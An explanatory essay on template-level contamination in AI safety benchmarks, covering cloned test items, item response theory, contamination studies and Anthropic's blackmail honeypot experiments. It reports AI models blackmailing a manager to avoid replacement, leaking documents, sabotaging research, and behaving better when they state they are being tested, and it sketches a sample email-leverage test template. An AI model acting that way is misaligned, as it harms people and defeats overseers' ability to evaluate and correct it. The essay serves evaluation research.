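# Template-level contamination in AI safety benchmarks, and what research on cloned test items implies

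## What is template-level contamination?

A benchmark is a set of questions, prompts or scenarios on which researchers score AI models, to compare them or to judge whether a model is safe to release. Contamination usually means that benchmark material has entered a model's training data and raised its score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Most work on contamination concerns leaked prompts, but template-level contamination can happen without a leak. Developers often write a benchmark by filling in one pattern many times, and a model trained on new prompts from the same pattern may score higher without having seen any of the benchmark's own prompts. Researchers in psychometrics, the science of measuring human abilities and traits, have dealt with a similar problem for decades in work on cloned test items, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

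### One template and three clones

In a hypothetical safety test, an AI assistant handles a company's email and can send messages without asking anyone. It learns from one email that a manager will replace it that evening, and from another that the same manager has taken secret payments from a supplier. The tester wants to know whether the assistant will use the payments as leverage. Filling in the details three different ways gives three prompts.

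| Assistant | Firm | Manager | Motive for resisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | a freight company | Dana Whitlock | Iris has instructions to cut fuel use; its replacement will put speed first |
| Otto | a private clinic | Marcus Oyelaran | Otto has instructions to guard patients' privacy; its replacement will share records with insurers |
| Vela | a publisher | Ruth Amsel | Vela has no special instructions; its replacement does the same job faster |

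Each row becomes an *item* once somebody writes it out and scores the answer. The *template* is the pattern behind the rows, and an *item family* is all the items it can produce. *Clones* are items in the same family that differ only in surface details. The *construct* is the ability or disposition the test should measure, here the tendency to misuse information to keep one's position. An *incidental* is a surface feature, such as the name Iris, that the test's author expects to have no effect on difficulty. A *radical* is a feature that changes how hard the item is or what solving it requires. A safety item is "hard" when the pull towards the bad action is strong. Removing the second email from the inbox would change a radical, because the assistant would have nothing to threaten the manager with.

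Exam boards produce questions in the same way. Gierl and Lai (2013), in *Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items*, call the template an "item model" and list half a dozen other names, including schema, blueprint and shell. Their example, a surgical licensing question about hernias, has seven slots, one for the patient's age and six for phrases giving details such as sex, the location of the pain and the physical findings. Gierl and Lai report that test developers use "clones" and "Franken-items" as insults for generated questions that look too much alike.

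A question from the GRE, the American admissions test for graduate school, shows why the likeness matters. *A Feasibility Study of On-the-Fly Item Generation in Adaptive Testing* (Bejar, Lawless and colleagues, 2003) builds a template from an item about a map on which 1 centimetre stands for 30 kilometres. The student must say which is greater, the distance on the map between two cities 2,000 kilometres apart, or 60 centimetres. The template varies the units, the scale (30, 60 or 90) and the real distance (2,000 or 4,000), and always sets the second quantity slightly below the first. This makes twelve items if centimetres are paired with kilometres and inches with miles, as in the printed samples. The first quantity is greater in all twelve, so a student who has practised on a few of them could answer the rest without doing any division. The email template has the same weakness, because leaving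 the payments alone is the right answer in every clone.

Calling a feature incidental is a guess until somebody tests it. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (2025), a review from the University of Graz, defines radicals as the features that test designers *hypothesize* will affect an item's statistical properties. Glas and van der Linden, in *Computerized adaptive testing with item cloning*, built a statistical model that lets those properties vary within a family of clones.

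For the email template, the guess would be partly wrong. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiments put 16 models in a very similar position, with an executive's affair in place of the payments. The company's own Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs when it had a goal that its replacement would abandon. It still did so in 86% of runs when it had no set goal and the emails described the replacement as having the same priorities. The same change took OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 80% to about zero. The motive was therefore nearly incidental for Claude Opus 4 but a radical for GPT-4.1. In a related scenario, Claude Opus 4 leaked confidential documents in 2% to 84% of runs, depending on which of eight goals it had. Even the AI's name can matter. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better in a research-sabotage scenario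 when the AI in the story was named Claude than when it had another name. So Vela's item may not be a clone of Iris's, at least for some models.

### Four kinds of training material

If Iris's item is in the benchmark, a model's training data might contain the same item word for word. It might contain a reworded version that keeps Iris, the freight company and the payments but uses different sentences. It might contain a new clone, about a fourth assistant at a bank, that someone wrote without copying from the benchmark. Or it might contain quite different material that teaches the construct, such as a discussion of why it is wrong to hold a secret over someone.

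Template-level contamination occurs when training on new clones of test items raises the score without a matching change in the construct. Material that teaches the construct can also raise the score, but then the higher score reflects a real change in the construct. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) likewise count prior exposure as contamination only when it lets a system reach the score by means other than the claimed capability. Kutasov and colleagues produced both kinds of material. They used Claude to write tens of thousands of scenarios similar in structure to their test scenarios, and they built a separate training set in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice.

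The boundary between a reworded item and a new clone is less clear. Angulo and colleagues distinguish them by whether keeping the benchmark secret would have prevented the exposure. Secrecy would have prevented exposure to a reworded item, because someone must have had the original to reword it, but a private test set does not protect against new clones. They classify clones as "distributional" contamination, where "the item is new, but the template is not", although this category is broader and covers any pattern so common in training that a model can skip the intended reasoning.

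Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, categorize contamination differently. They call a training example a *semantic duplicate* of a test item if it shares the item's logical core under different wording, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. A close clone can meet that definition. They also track which items gain. A model may improve on an item because it trained on that item's own duplicates, or because it trained on duplicates, exact or semantic, of *other* items in the benchmark. Only the second kind of improvement shows that the model has learned something common to the set.

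Developers usually screen training data for benchmark items by matching strings. The filter for GPT-3 flagged runs of 13 words shared with a benchmark item, and the one for GPT-4 flagged shared stretches of 50 characters. Both catch exact copies, but they catch a reworded item only if a long enough run of the original text remains, which it rarely does. Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates of benchmark items in the training data of Olmo 3, whose developers publish that data, and ran the filters on them. The 13-word filter removed 6.09% of the duplicates for CodeForces, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, and 0.10% for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The 50-character filter removed 6.52% and 0.27%, respectively. All the methods they tried, taken together, removed 10.87% and 0.57%.

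The filter compares training text with the benchmark's own items, so it misses a new clone like the story about the bank, which is not even a loose copy of any of them. If the template is a literal form with blanks, a filter can find the fixed sentences that recur in every clone. But language models can now write each item afresh from a general description, and items made that way need not share a single sentence. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write 8,376 items this way, from two fixed generation prompts and ten contexts for each of 28 behavioural tendencies.

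### A higher score without a higher ability

Practice on clones can raise a score without improving the ability being tested. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) suggests why, using GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. A model that has seen three such problems may still have to reason through the fourth, so a correct answer is evidence of reasoning. Once a model has seen ten thousand, a correct answer is no longer evidence of reasoning, because it may have come from completing a familiar pattern.

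Template-level contamination is a testable hypothesis. If it is right, a model's score should rise on unseen items from the families it trained on, but much less, or not at all, on other families that measure the same construct. Spiesberger and colleagues have measured a closely related pattern in language models, which they call *shallow generalization*, in which the gain reaches unseen items of the same benchmark but not related benchmarks. The Graz review describes something similar in people, whose gains from practice stay within narrow, test-specific abilities.

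To illustrate the prediction with made-up numbers, suppose a model taking the email test leaves the payments alone in 60% of items before training, and in 95% of new clones after training on several hundred others. The tester then tries a *held-out family*, an unpublished set of items that played no part in the training. In this family, an assistant about to lose its job can quietly delete its successor's files. If the model behaves well in 60% of these items both before and after training, the gain is specific to the email template. If it goes from 60% to 90%, the training has probably changed the disposition, and it would be unfair to call the gain contamination just because the training items resembled the test.

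Angulo and colleagues recommend scoring a model on the original items and on transformed ones, with renamed characters, altered numbers or freshly generated instances, and reporting the difference. This exposes a model that depends on the surface details of the originals, but it can miss template-level contamination. A model that has practised on hundreds of varied clones should do about equally well on both sets, so the difference will be near zero even if the whole gain is confined to the template.

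### Abilities and dispositions

"Ability" describes what the map question measures, but it is an awkward word for what the email test measures. Romero and colleagues distinguish a capability, which is what a subject can do, from a propensity, which is what it *tends* to do. Safety tests mostly measure propensities, which the older word *disposition* also covers. Leaving an email unsent takes no skill, so a model that fails the email test does not fail for lack of skill. Psychometric research on cloned items mostly concerns abilities such as reasoning and arithmetic, so its findings apply to safety tests by analogy. Only experiments on models can show how far the analogy holds.

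Recognising a maths test does not make a student better at maths, but a model that recognises a test of its conduct can behave well because it is being tested. In one version of the blackmail scenario, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in an evaluation. Anthropic cautions that what a model states may not be what drives its behaviour. Still, training on clones could plausibly teach a model to recognise the scenario, which would raise its score without changing its conduct elsewhere.

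*Item response theory* (IRT) gives a more exact way to talk about all this. It is a family of statistical models that predict each response from a property of the test-taker and properties of the item. The two-parameter logistic model, which AIR's *Two-Parameter Logistic Model* credits to Birnbaum (1968), gives the probability P of a correct response as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's level on the construct. The item's difficulty, b, is the value of θ at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of success. The item's discrimination, a, determines how steeply that chance rises around b, and so how sharply the item separates test-takers just below b from those just above it. With a = 1, b = 0 and θ = 1, the exponential is exp(−1), or about 0.37, so P is 1/1.37, or about 0.73.

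Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied this model to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 language models, treating the language models as test-takers and safe responses as correct answers. θ therefore measures whatever the benchmark rewards. Language models with a high θ on benchmarks of harmful requests tended to have a low θ on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Under a curve that only rises, a language model that refuses every request would get the highest score for caution.

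Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, object to the rising curve for this reason. In their example, a subject chooses between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, and a subject can miss it by being too timid or too reckless. They therefore give each item a lower limit, b₁, and an upper limit, b₂, and multiply two logistic curves, one that rises at b₁ and one that falls at b₂. Success is likely only when θ is between the limits. When the upper limit goes to infinity, the falling curve has no effect and the model reduces to the two-parameter model. The email test fits this simpler model, because an assistant can't fail it by blackmailing too little.

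The two-parameter model also shows why results from one family can never establish whether a gain is real. For a given a, P depends only on the difference θ − b. Suppose an AI model has θ = 0 and a family has a = 1 and b = 0, so that P is 0.5. Training that raises θ to 1 raises P to 0.73. So does training that leaves θ at 0 but makes this family easier for this one AI model, as if b had dropped to −1. (Strictly, this violates the two-parameter model's assumption that b is the same for every test-taker.) Adding more items from the same family will not separate the two explanations. A second family for the same construct will, if it starts from the same values and the training has not changed its difficulty. P for that family rises to 0.73 if θ has risen to 1, and stays at 0.5 if θ has not changed.

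## How much can training on cloned items raise a language model's score?

In experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues, training on cloned items changed accuracy on unseen items of the same benchmark by between −8.5 and +22 percentage points. They searched Olmo 3's training data for duplicates of four benchmarks, then fine-tuned models (trained them further) on duplicates of three. They also tested the models on other benchmarks from roughly the same domains to see whether any gains carried over. All these benchmarks measure abilities, and safety training on lookalike scenarios raises separate questions.

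### Duplicates already in the training data

A semantic duplicate may share almost no text with the original, so Spiesberger and colleagues searched for duplicates with an embedding model, which converts texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar content. They searched about 260 gigabytes of text, made up of a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all the data from the later stages that turned the raw model into an assistant. For each MBPP and CodeForces item, they took the closest 0.1% of the training texts and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to classify up to 100 of these from each dataset by whether they contained the same task as the test item or a task that included it.

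Every MBPP item and 75.9% of the CodeForces items had at least one semantic duplicate. The CodeForces figure is probably too low, because the search covered so little of the pretraining data and because the judge was strict, missing 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which human annotators had found the test problem inside a more general training problem.

But the definition of a duplicate is broad. In 63.2% of the confirmed CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems had different statements and shared only an algorithm. One MBPP item asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list, which the same algorithm finds. A teacher would call these separate exercises on the same topic. Another MBPP item asks for the volume of a sphere. Its duplicate is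 a short C function meant to compute this volume, and any large collection of code will contain something similar. The function gives the wrong answer because 4/3 in C rounds down to 1.

Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates of MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, but they did find exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles. The copies were in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning stage, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for good answers. Olmo's developers, who have since fixed the error, had reported ZebraLogic scores of 18% after the first stage of assistant training, 28.4% after the second and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning stage therefore added 4.5 points, less than the 10.4 points added by the second stage, where Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates.

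Olmo's developers had filtered their data, but their method removes only 5.83% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.10% of the MBPP ones. The method Anthropic describes for Claude Opus 4.5 removes 0.78% and 0.04%. Neither does better than the GPT-3 and GPT-4 filters. Of nine model releases in the same study, only Gemini 2.5's mentions a semantic filter, and Google gives no details. Some developers now add a semantic assessment to string matching, as *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes for a comparison of 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items. This comparison targets reuse and close paraphrase, so a new clone could still get through.

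### Training on half of each benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect of duplicates on the score, since the presence of duplicates alone does not show it. They split each benchmark into "seen" and "unseen" halves, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of the seen half, and tested it on the original items of both. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied worked solutions for the fine-tuning.

MuSR suits the experiment because it already comes from templates. Each mystery starts from a tree of facts about the suspects' means, motive and opportunity, which a language model turns into a long story. The test-taker must pick the murderer from two suspects. Spiesberger and colleagues made three kinds of duplicate, each less like the original than the last: a new story from the same tree, a story with one suspicious but irrelevant fact changed, and a story with everything about the innocent suspect changed.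 For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues and swapped categories, such as colours for shapes. For MBPP, they had Claude paraphrase the exercises and write new Python solutions.

The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column is for the control benchmark, which is TrueDetective (detective puzzles) for MuSR, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval (short Python functions) for MBPP.

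| Benchmark | Fine-tuning material | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates, three kinds | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| | Similar text, not duplicates | – | 65.3–68.6 | 25.1–26.7 |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Reworded puzzles | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
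| | Reworded, shuffled and swapped | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| | Similar text, not duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | Similar text, not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, scores rose as much on the unseen half as on the seen half, and training on semantic duplicates raised them as much as training on exact ones. What Olmo 3 learned therefore applied to the whole family of mysteries. The size of the gain also depended on which model wrote the training solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 91.6% on these mysteries, and a model trained on its solutions came within about five points of that. With solutions from GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0%, Olmo 3 reached only about 82%.

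On ZebraLogic, by contrast, training on reworded puzzles made almost no difference, and training on puzzles with all three changes combined lowered Olmo 3's score by more than eight points on both halves. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the combined changes made both the puzzles and Claude's solutions too different in form from the test. Training on exact duplicates raised the score on the unseen half by 6.5 points, but many of those puzzles were already in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data, so that half was not entirely unseen.

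On MBPP, training on exact duplicates raised the model's score by 16.6 points on the seen half and 2.4 on the unseen half, so the model mostly learned the particular exercises. Training on semantic duplicates raised the two halves by similar amounts, 8.7 and 7.2 points.

Training on text that only resembled the benchmark gave no clear gain. Spiesberger and colleagues tested this with the training texts whose embeddings were closest to the benchmark items, leaving out the duplicates. The lack of gain is probably because an embedding mostly captures what a text is about, and two texts can share a subject without sharing a method of solution. For example, an exercise on reversing a list resembles one on sorting a list, but a model that can do the first may still fail the second. For ZebraLogic, the nearest texts were mostly far easier puzzles of the same sort, and practice on those may have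 taught habits that fail on hard ones.

This comparison is more informative for MBPP than for MuSR, because the closest match to any MuSR item had an embedding similarity of only about 0.4, where identical texts score 1. On CodeForces, almost no pairs below 0.35 were duplicates, while 60% to 85% of those above 0.8 were. The MuSR result therefore rules out a gain from extra training on loosely related text, but it doesn't show how training on a few hundred detective puzzles from another source would have affected the score.

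### Did the models learn anything general?

Olmo 3's MuSR score rose by 20 points while its TrueDetective score hardly moved. The gap could reflect shallow generalization, but scores on a test that is far too hard for a model can also stay flat even when the model improves. Olmo 3 began at 28% on TrueDetective, where random guessing gets about 24%.

A rough calculation shows how much the flat score can rule out. Adding a floor c for lucky guesses to the two-parameter model gives

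P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Each MuSR question has two suspects, so c is 0.5. With a = 1, going from 66% to 87% takes a rise in θ of about 1.8. TrueDetective has a c of about 0.24. If the ability behind both tests had risen by 1.8, Olmo 3's TrueDetective score should have gone from 28% to about 44%, which would have been easy to detect. If only half the gain were general, it should have gone to about 34%. Each score has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 3.3 points, so chance error could easily hide a rise from 28% to 34%.

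On these assumptions, the control is evidence against the idea that the whole MuSR gain was general detective skill, but a good part of it could still have been. Even this conclusion may be too strong, because it assumes that both tests measure one ability equally sharply and that 28% is really above chance. Spiesberger and colleagues call their flat controls only weak evidence against transfer. ARC-Challenge is also a weak control, because science questions have little to do with logic grids.

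HumanEval is a much better control for MBPP, and scores on it rose by 11.7 points, more than on either half of MBPP. This result is also firmer than the 7.2-point rise on MBPP's unseen half, at about 2.2 standard errors compared with only about 1.5, if the runs are treated as independent. The training material could plausibly have taught real programming skill, because Claude had to solve each exercise by a different method from the original and explain each line in a comment.

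A gain of that kind would not be contamination. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) similarly defines contamination as overlap between training and test data, and lists "prior task understanding" among the things that can raise a score without such overlap. Still, HumanEval and MBPP are so alike that practice on one may also prepare a model for the other, and a less similar programming test would have been more informative.

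Training on some of a benchmark's templates can also raise scores on its other templates. *LPDS* (2026) used GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics problems into templates. It fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on variations of 70% of the templates and kept 15% for the final test. The sets of training variations differed in difficulty, but every set raised accuracy on the unseen templates. The model must have learned something that applies beyond a single template, but this too could be shallow generalization, because all the templates belong to one benchmark.

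### A smaller dose

To get closer to ordinary training than a set made up entirely of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues first estimated how common duplicates are. For a typical MBPP item, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of training texts were true duplicates, or about 4 in every 10,000 training texts. They then built a set of 10,000 ordinary training examples and replaced 500 of them with semantic duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries, four for each mystery. One comparison set had no duplicates, and another had four exact copies of each mystery. They trained three base models, which had not yet had any assistant training, on each set for ten epochs (ten passes through the data).

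The duplication rate is realistic for a single item but less so for the whole benchmark. All 125 items had duplicates at once, so murder mysteries made up 5% of the training set. The rate comes from MBPP, whose short Python exercises for beginners are very common, whereas the search had found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The experiment therefore shows what would happen if MuSR duplicates were as common in training data as MBPP duplicates.

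| Model | Before training | Epoch | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 49.8 | 5 | 57.4 | 56.5 | 55.5 |
| | | 10 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2 | 5 | 53.8 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| | | 10 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.1 | 5 | 56.4 | 69.0 | 73.6 |
| | | 10 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

These accuracies are for the unseen half. At epoch 10, each model trained on semantic duplicates scored 10 to 11 points higher than in its clean run, and all three differences are statistically significant. An earlier summary, *soft contamination*, gave a higher estimate of 13 to 19 points for unseen items in the realistic runs.

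The Olmo result is the weakest of the three (p = 0.037). At epoch 5 the run with semantic duplicates was slightly behind the clean run. Between epochs 5 and 10 it gained 5.9 points, while the clean run lost 6.4 and ended close to the 50% expected from guessing between two suspects. The clean run's decline therefore accounts for slightly more than half of the change in the gap. The run with duplicates finished 5 points above the clean run's epoch 5 score. Duplicates may have protected the model from a similar decline, but the experiment was not designed to measure that effect. The Qwen models give better evidence, since their clean runs improved and the gap was already significant at epoch 5. Qwen3-8B's run with duplicates also improved modestly on TrueDetective, which may again reflect some general learning.

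Training on exact copies affected the models differently. Both Qwen models scored at least 99% on the seen half, which looks like memorization, but they also did about as well on the unseen half as they did after training on semantic duplicates. Olmo scored 75.5% on the seen half and did not improve on the unseen half.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found memorization without generalization. They pretrained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on data with up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Scores jumped at around 100 copies. When they reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to the level of an uncontaminated model, which was practically zero. Models this small could not solve competition problems without contamination, so they may have lacked the skills needed to generalize.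 Olmo 3 and the Qwen models are at least 20 times larger, and in the MuSR experiment Olmo 3 also had worked solutions whose method it could copy.

### Two earlier studies

Researchers already knew that practice on a type of question could raise scores without any leak. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025; first released in 2024) compared 56 base models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. For the same amount of training computation, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to half a point after the three researchers gave every model the same practice, either about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks or about 600,000 mathematics problems.

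They also tested whether leaked answers could explain the newer models' lead. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, newer models had no clear advantage when the researchers scored each possible answer by the probability the model assigned it as a continuation of the question. When the researchers listed the same answers as lettered options, the newer models led by 12 and 11 points. Memorized answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models were apparently better at multiple choice. They also lost most of their lead on MMLU when the researchers removed the lettered options.

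A question format is much broader than a template, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard training on it as cheating. They compare it to runners training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, and would rather give every model the same preparation than try to forbid it. Their result still matters for clones, because if familiarity with lettered options alone can add 11 or 12 points, a benchmark gain may combine practice effects from the format, the template and the particular item.

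In the other study, *Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination*, Mehrbakhsh, Garigliotti and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 reword a request to add two numbers, kept seven of the wordings and combined them with 1,000 pairs of numbers. Llama-2 7B did best when asked to "Find the sum of" the numbers and worst when told to "Perform an addition operation on the numerical values". The wording should have been an incidental, but for this model it was a radical. After fine-tuning, the model sometimes did better on new sums in an easy wording than on sums from its training data in a hard one. A tester who rewords a benchmark and looks for a drop in accuracy could easily mistake the effect of a harder wording for contamination, or miss contamination because the new wording is easier.

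Mehrbakhsh and colleagues also varied the mix of wordings in the training data. A model trained on each sum in four different wordings averaged 61.4% on three wordings it had not trained on, while a model trained on each sum four times in the same wording averaged 71.0%. The researchers suggest that a constant wording let training focus on the addition. This was one small model on one arithmetic task, but it suggests that more varied clones don't always produce a larger gain.

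### Reinforcement learning on generated tasks

Spiesberger and colleagues did not examine the environments that developers now use for reinforcement learning, in which software may generate endless tasks and score the answers. Each generator is in effect a template. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark that measures how much agents learn from training tasks, warns that when those tasks demonstrate the test procedure directly, "improvement may reflect template reuse". It therefore spreads the rules of a simulated business across five training tasks and recombines them in five test tasks.

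Training on one set of generated tasks can also raise a model's score on another. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 small games displayed as text grids. Its average return on new instances of those games (on a scale from −1 to 1) rose from 0.012 to 0.319. Its accuracy on Reasoning Gym, a separate collection of generated puzzles, rose from 56.04% to 63.48%. Training on 100 mathematics problems instead raised accuracy almost as much, to 62.29%, so most of the Reasoning Gym gain probably has little to do with games. The changes were inconclusive on MathArena, which uses mathematics competitions, and SWE-bench, which uses real software issues.

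Coding agents offer stronger evidence of transfer. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the number of solved tasks on all six benchmarks tested, including the four less similar to the training tasks. The model went from 1 solved task to 8 on Terminal-Bench 3 and from 0 to 5 on Terminal-Bench 4. On SWE-Marathon, whose builds take hours and resemble nothing in the training, its score rose by more than 14 points, though this was only four more tasks. Four of the six gains are individually significant, before correcting for testing six benchmarks.

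A high score on one family of items does not guarantee improvement on other tests. In *Reasoning Core*, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) replaced a fifth of a model's training data with examples from 50 task generators, using ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. A 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 33.1 to 41.7 on DROP, a reading test, but by less than two points on three other reasoning benchmarks. Training on SynLogic, a rival collection of generated logic puzzles, led to a slightly lower DROP score than training without generated data.

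They also fine-tuned a smaller model on each of 95 Reasoning Gym tasks separately. It scored at least 0.90 on six of them, including graph colouring. Training on the tasks it fully mastered transferred no better to other benchmarks than training on the rest, and the best transfer came from tasks on which it finished with a middling score. Sileo and colleagues suggest that a near-perfect score may reflect mastery of a narrow range of outputs. Their audit also found serious defects in 13 of 105 Reasoning Gym tasks, including a scorer that gave full credit for any answer that wasn't blank, so a high score may mean even less in some families.

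## What happens when safety training resembles the safety test?

A model can learn to score almost perfectly on the test without behaving better elsewhere. Anthropic has published the most detailed example. After Claude 4 models blackmailed people in a safety test involving fictional companies, Kutasov and colleagues trained experimental versions of Claude on thousands of scenarios that resembled the test, and compared the results with those from training on quite different material. Anthropic also used similar scenarios to train two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both often wrote that they seemed to be in a test, so their good scores are hard to interpret.

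### Training on lookalike scenarios

Kutasov and colleagues tested their models on *honeypots*, scenarios that give a model an apparent opportunity to misbehave, in this case by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research, or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over the three kinds of scenario. Its pretraining ended before Anthropic publicly described the blackmail scenario, so its pretraining data could not have included accounts of that scenario.

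The team first trained on scenarios that resembled the test, giving an assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. In one, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats may soon be replaced by a rival product whose hasty checks have led to expensive failures, and staff emails suggest tampering with the rival. A model that learns not to tamper with the rival has also practised the answer to the sabotage test.

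The team kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted (some 30 million tokens, or word fragments) and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. Every transcript showed the right behaviour in a situation much like the test, yet the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Choosing transcripts with the model that scores responses in Anthropic's ordinary training was even less effective.

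Changing how the assistant explained itself had a much larger effect. While generating the responses, the team added an instruction to the prompt, for instance to be open about uncertainty and to leave final decisions to people, then removed it before training. With the instruction, the assistant devoted more of its response to its ethical reasons, whereas earlier it had tended to pass over the bad option without comment. Training on the best set of these responses cut misbehaviour to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%. As with Olmo 3 and the murder mysteries, the quality of the training responses mattered a lot.

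### Advice instead of lookalikes

In the team's other training set, the user has the dilemma and the AI only advises. In one example, a security architect for a power grid worries about fast-moving attacks. The grid's rules require human approval for any defensive measure that affects more than 10% of capacity, and the architect asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to pick a number, asks what went wrong in an earlier accident with automation, and suggests letting small, reversible measures run without approval. Claude has no tools in this example, is not about to be replaced, and knows no secret it could exploit.

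Three million tokens of such advice did as well on the honeypots as 85 million tokens of lookalikes.

| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Lookalikes in which the assistant resists | about 30 million | 15% |
| Lookalikes in which it also gives ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
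| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The decisive comparison came from Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, in which one AI model puts the target model through many simulated situations and an AI judge scores the transcripts. On an older version of this assessment, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on the smaller and larger sets of lookalikes. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on lookalikes did not reduce misalignment on these broader measures. Yet a developer who saw only the honeypot results would have judged the advice model and the model trained on the larger lookalike set equally safe.

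This is close to the pattern that template-level contamination predicts, and it is better evidence than a comparison of released models would be, because both datasets were used to train the same starting model. But the datasets differed in more than their scenarios. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude compared each response with the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave) and rewrote the response to fit. Without this step, training on advice left the misalignment rate at 19%, barely better than no training. The lookalike responses came from a simpler process, which may explain some of the poor results on the broader assessment. A cleaner experiment would rewrite both sets of responses in the same way.

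The team also tried many datasets while tracking the same honeypot scores. The dataset that scored best was probably helped a little by luck, so its score will somewhat overstate how well it works. This matters less for the broader assessment, which is the main basis for the case against the lookalikes.

Training material that resembled the test even less also helped. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the constitution does not mention the honeypot scenarios and the team did not aim the stories at blackmail. Adding tool definitions and more varied instructions to ordinary chat exercises also made honeypot scores improve faster during reinforcement learning, even though the tools were of no use in the exercises. A safety score can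 therefore rise substantially without practice on the template.

### The released models

According to Kutasov and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only production models that Anthropic trained on the lookalike scenarios. In the system card for Sonnet 4.5, the safety report released with the model, Anthropic says the model took deceptive actions twice across about 52,000 honeypot prompts. Earlier Claude models had misbehaved consistently in these settings.

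Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in situations far from its training data much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models, which had no training that resembled the test. This supports the same conclusion as the experiments on Sonnet 4, but it is weaker evidence because the models being compared differ in many other ways.

Anthropic disclosed some of the overlap when it released Sonnet 4.5. To study the model's internal workings, it used 100 "synthetic honeypots", which it described in the system card as coming "from a distribution very similar to ones we used in training." Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, but its output in more than 80 included a statement that it seemed to be in a test.

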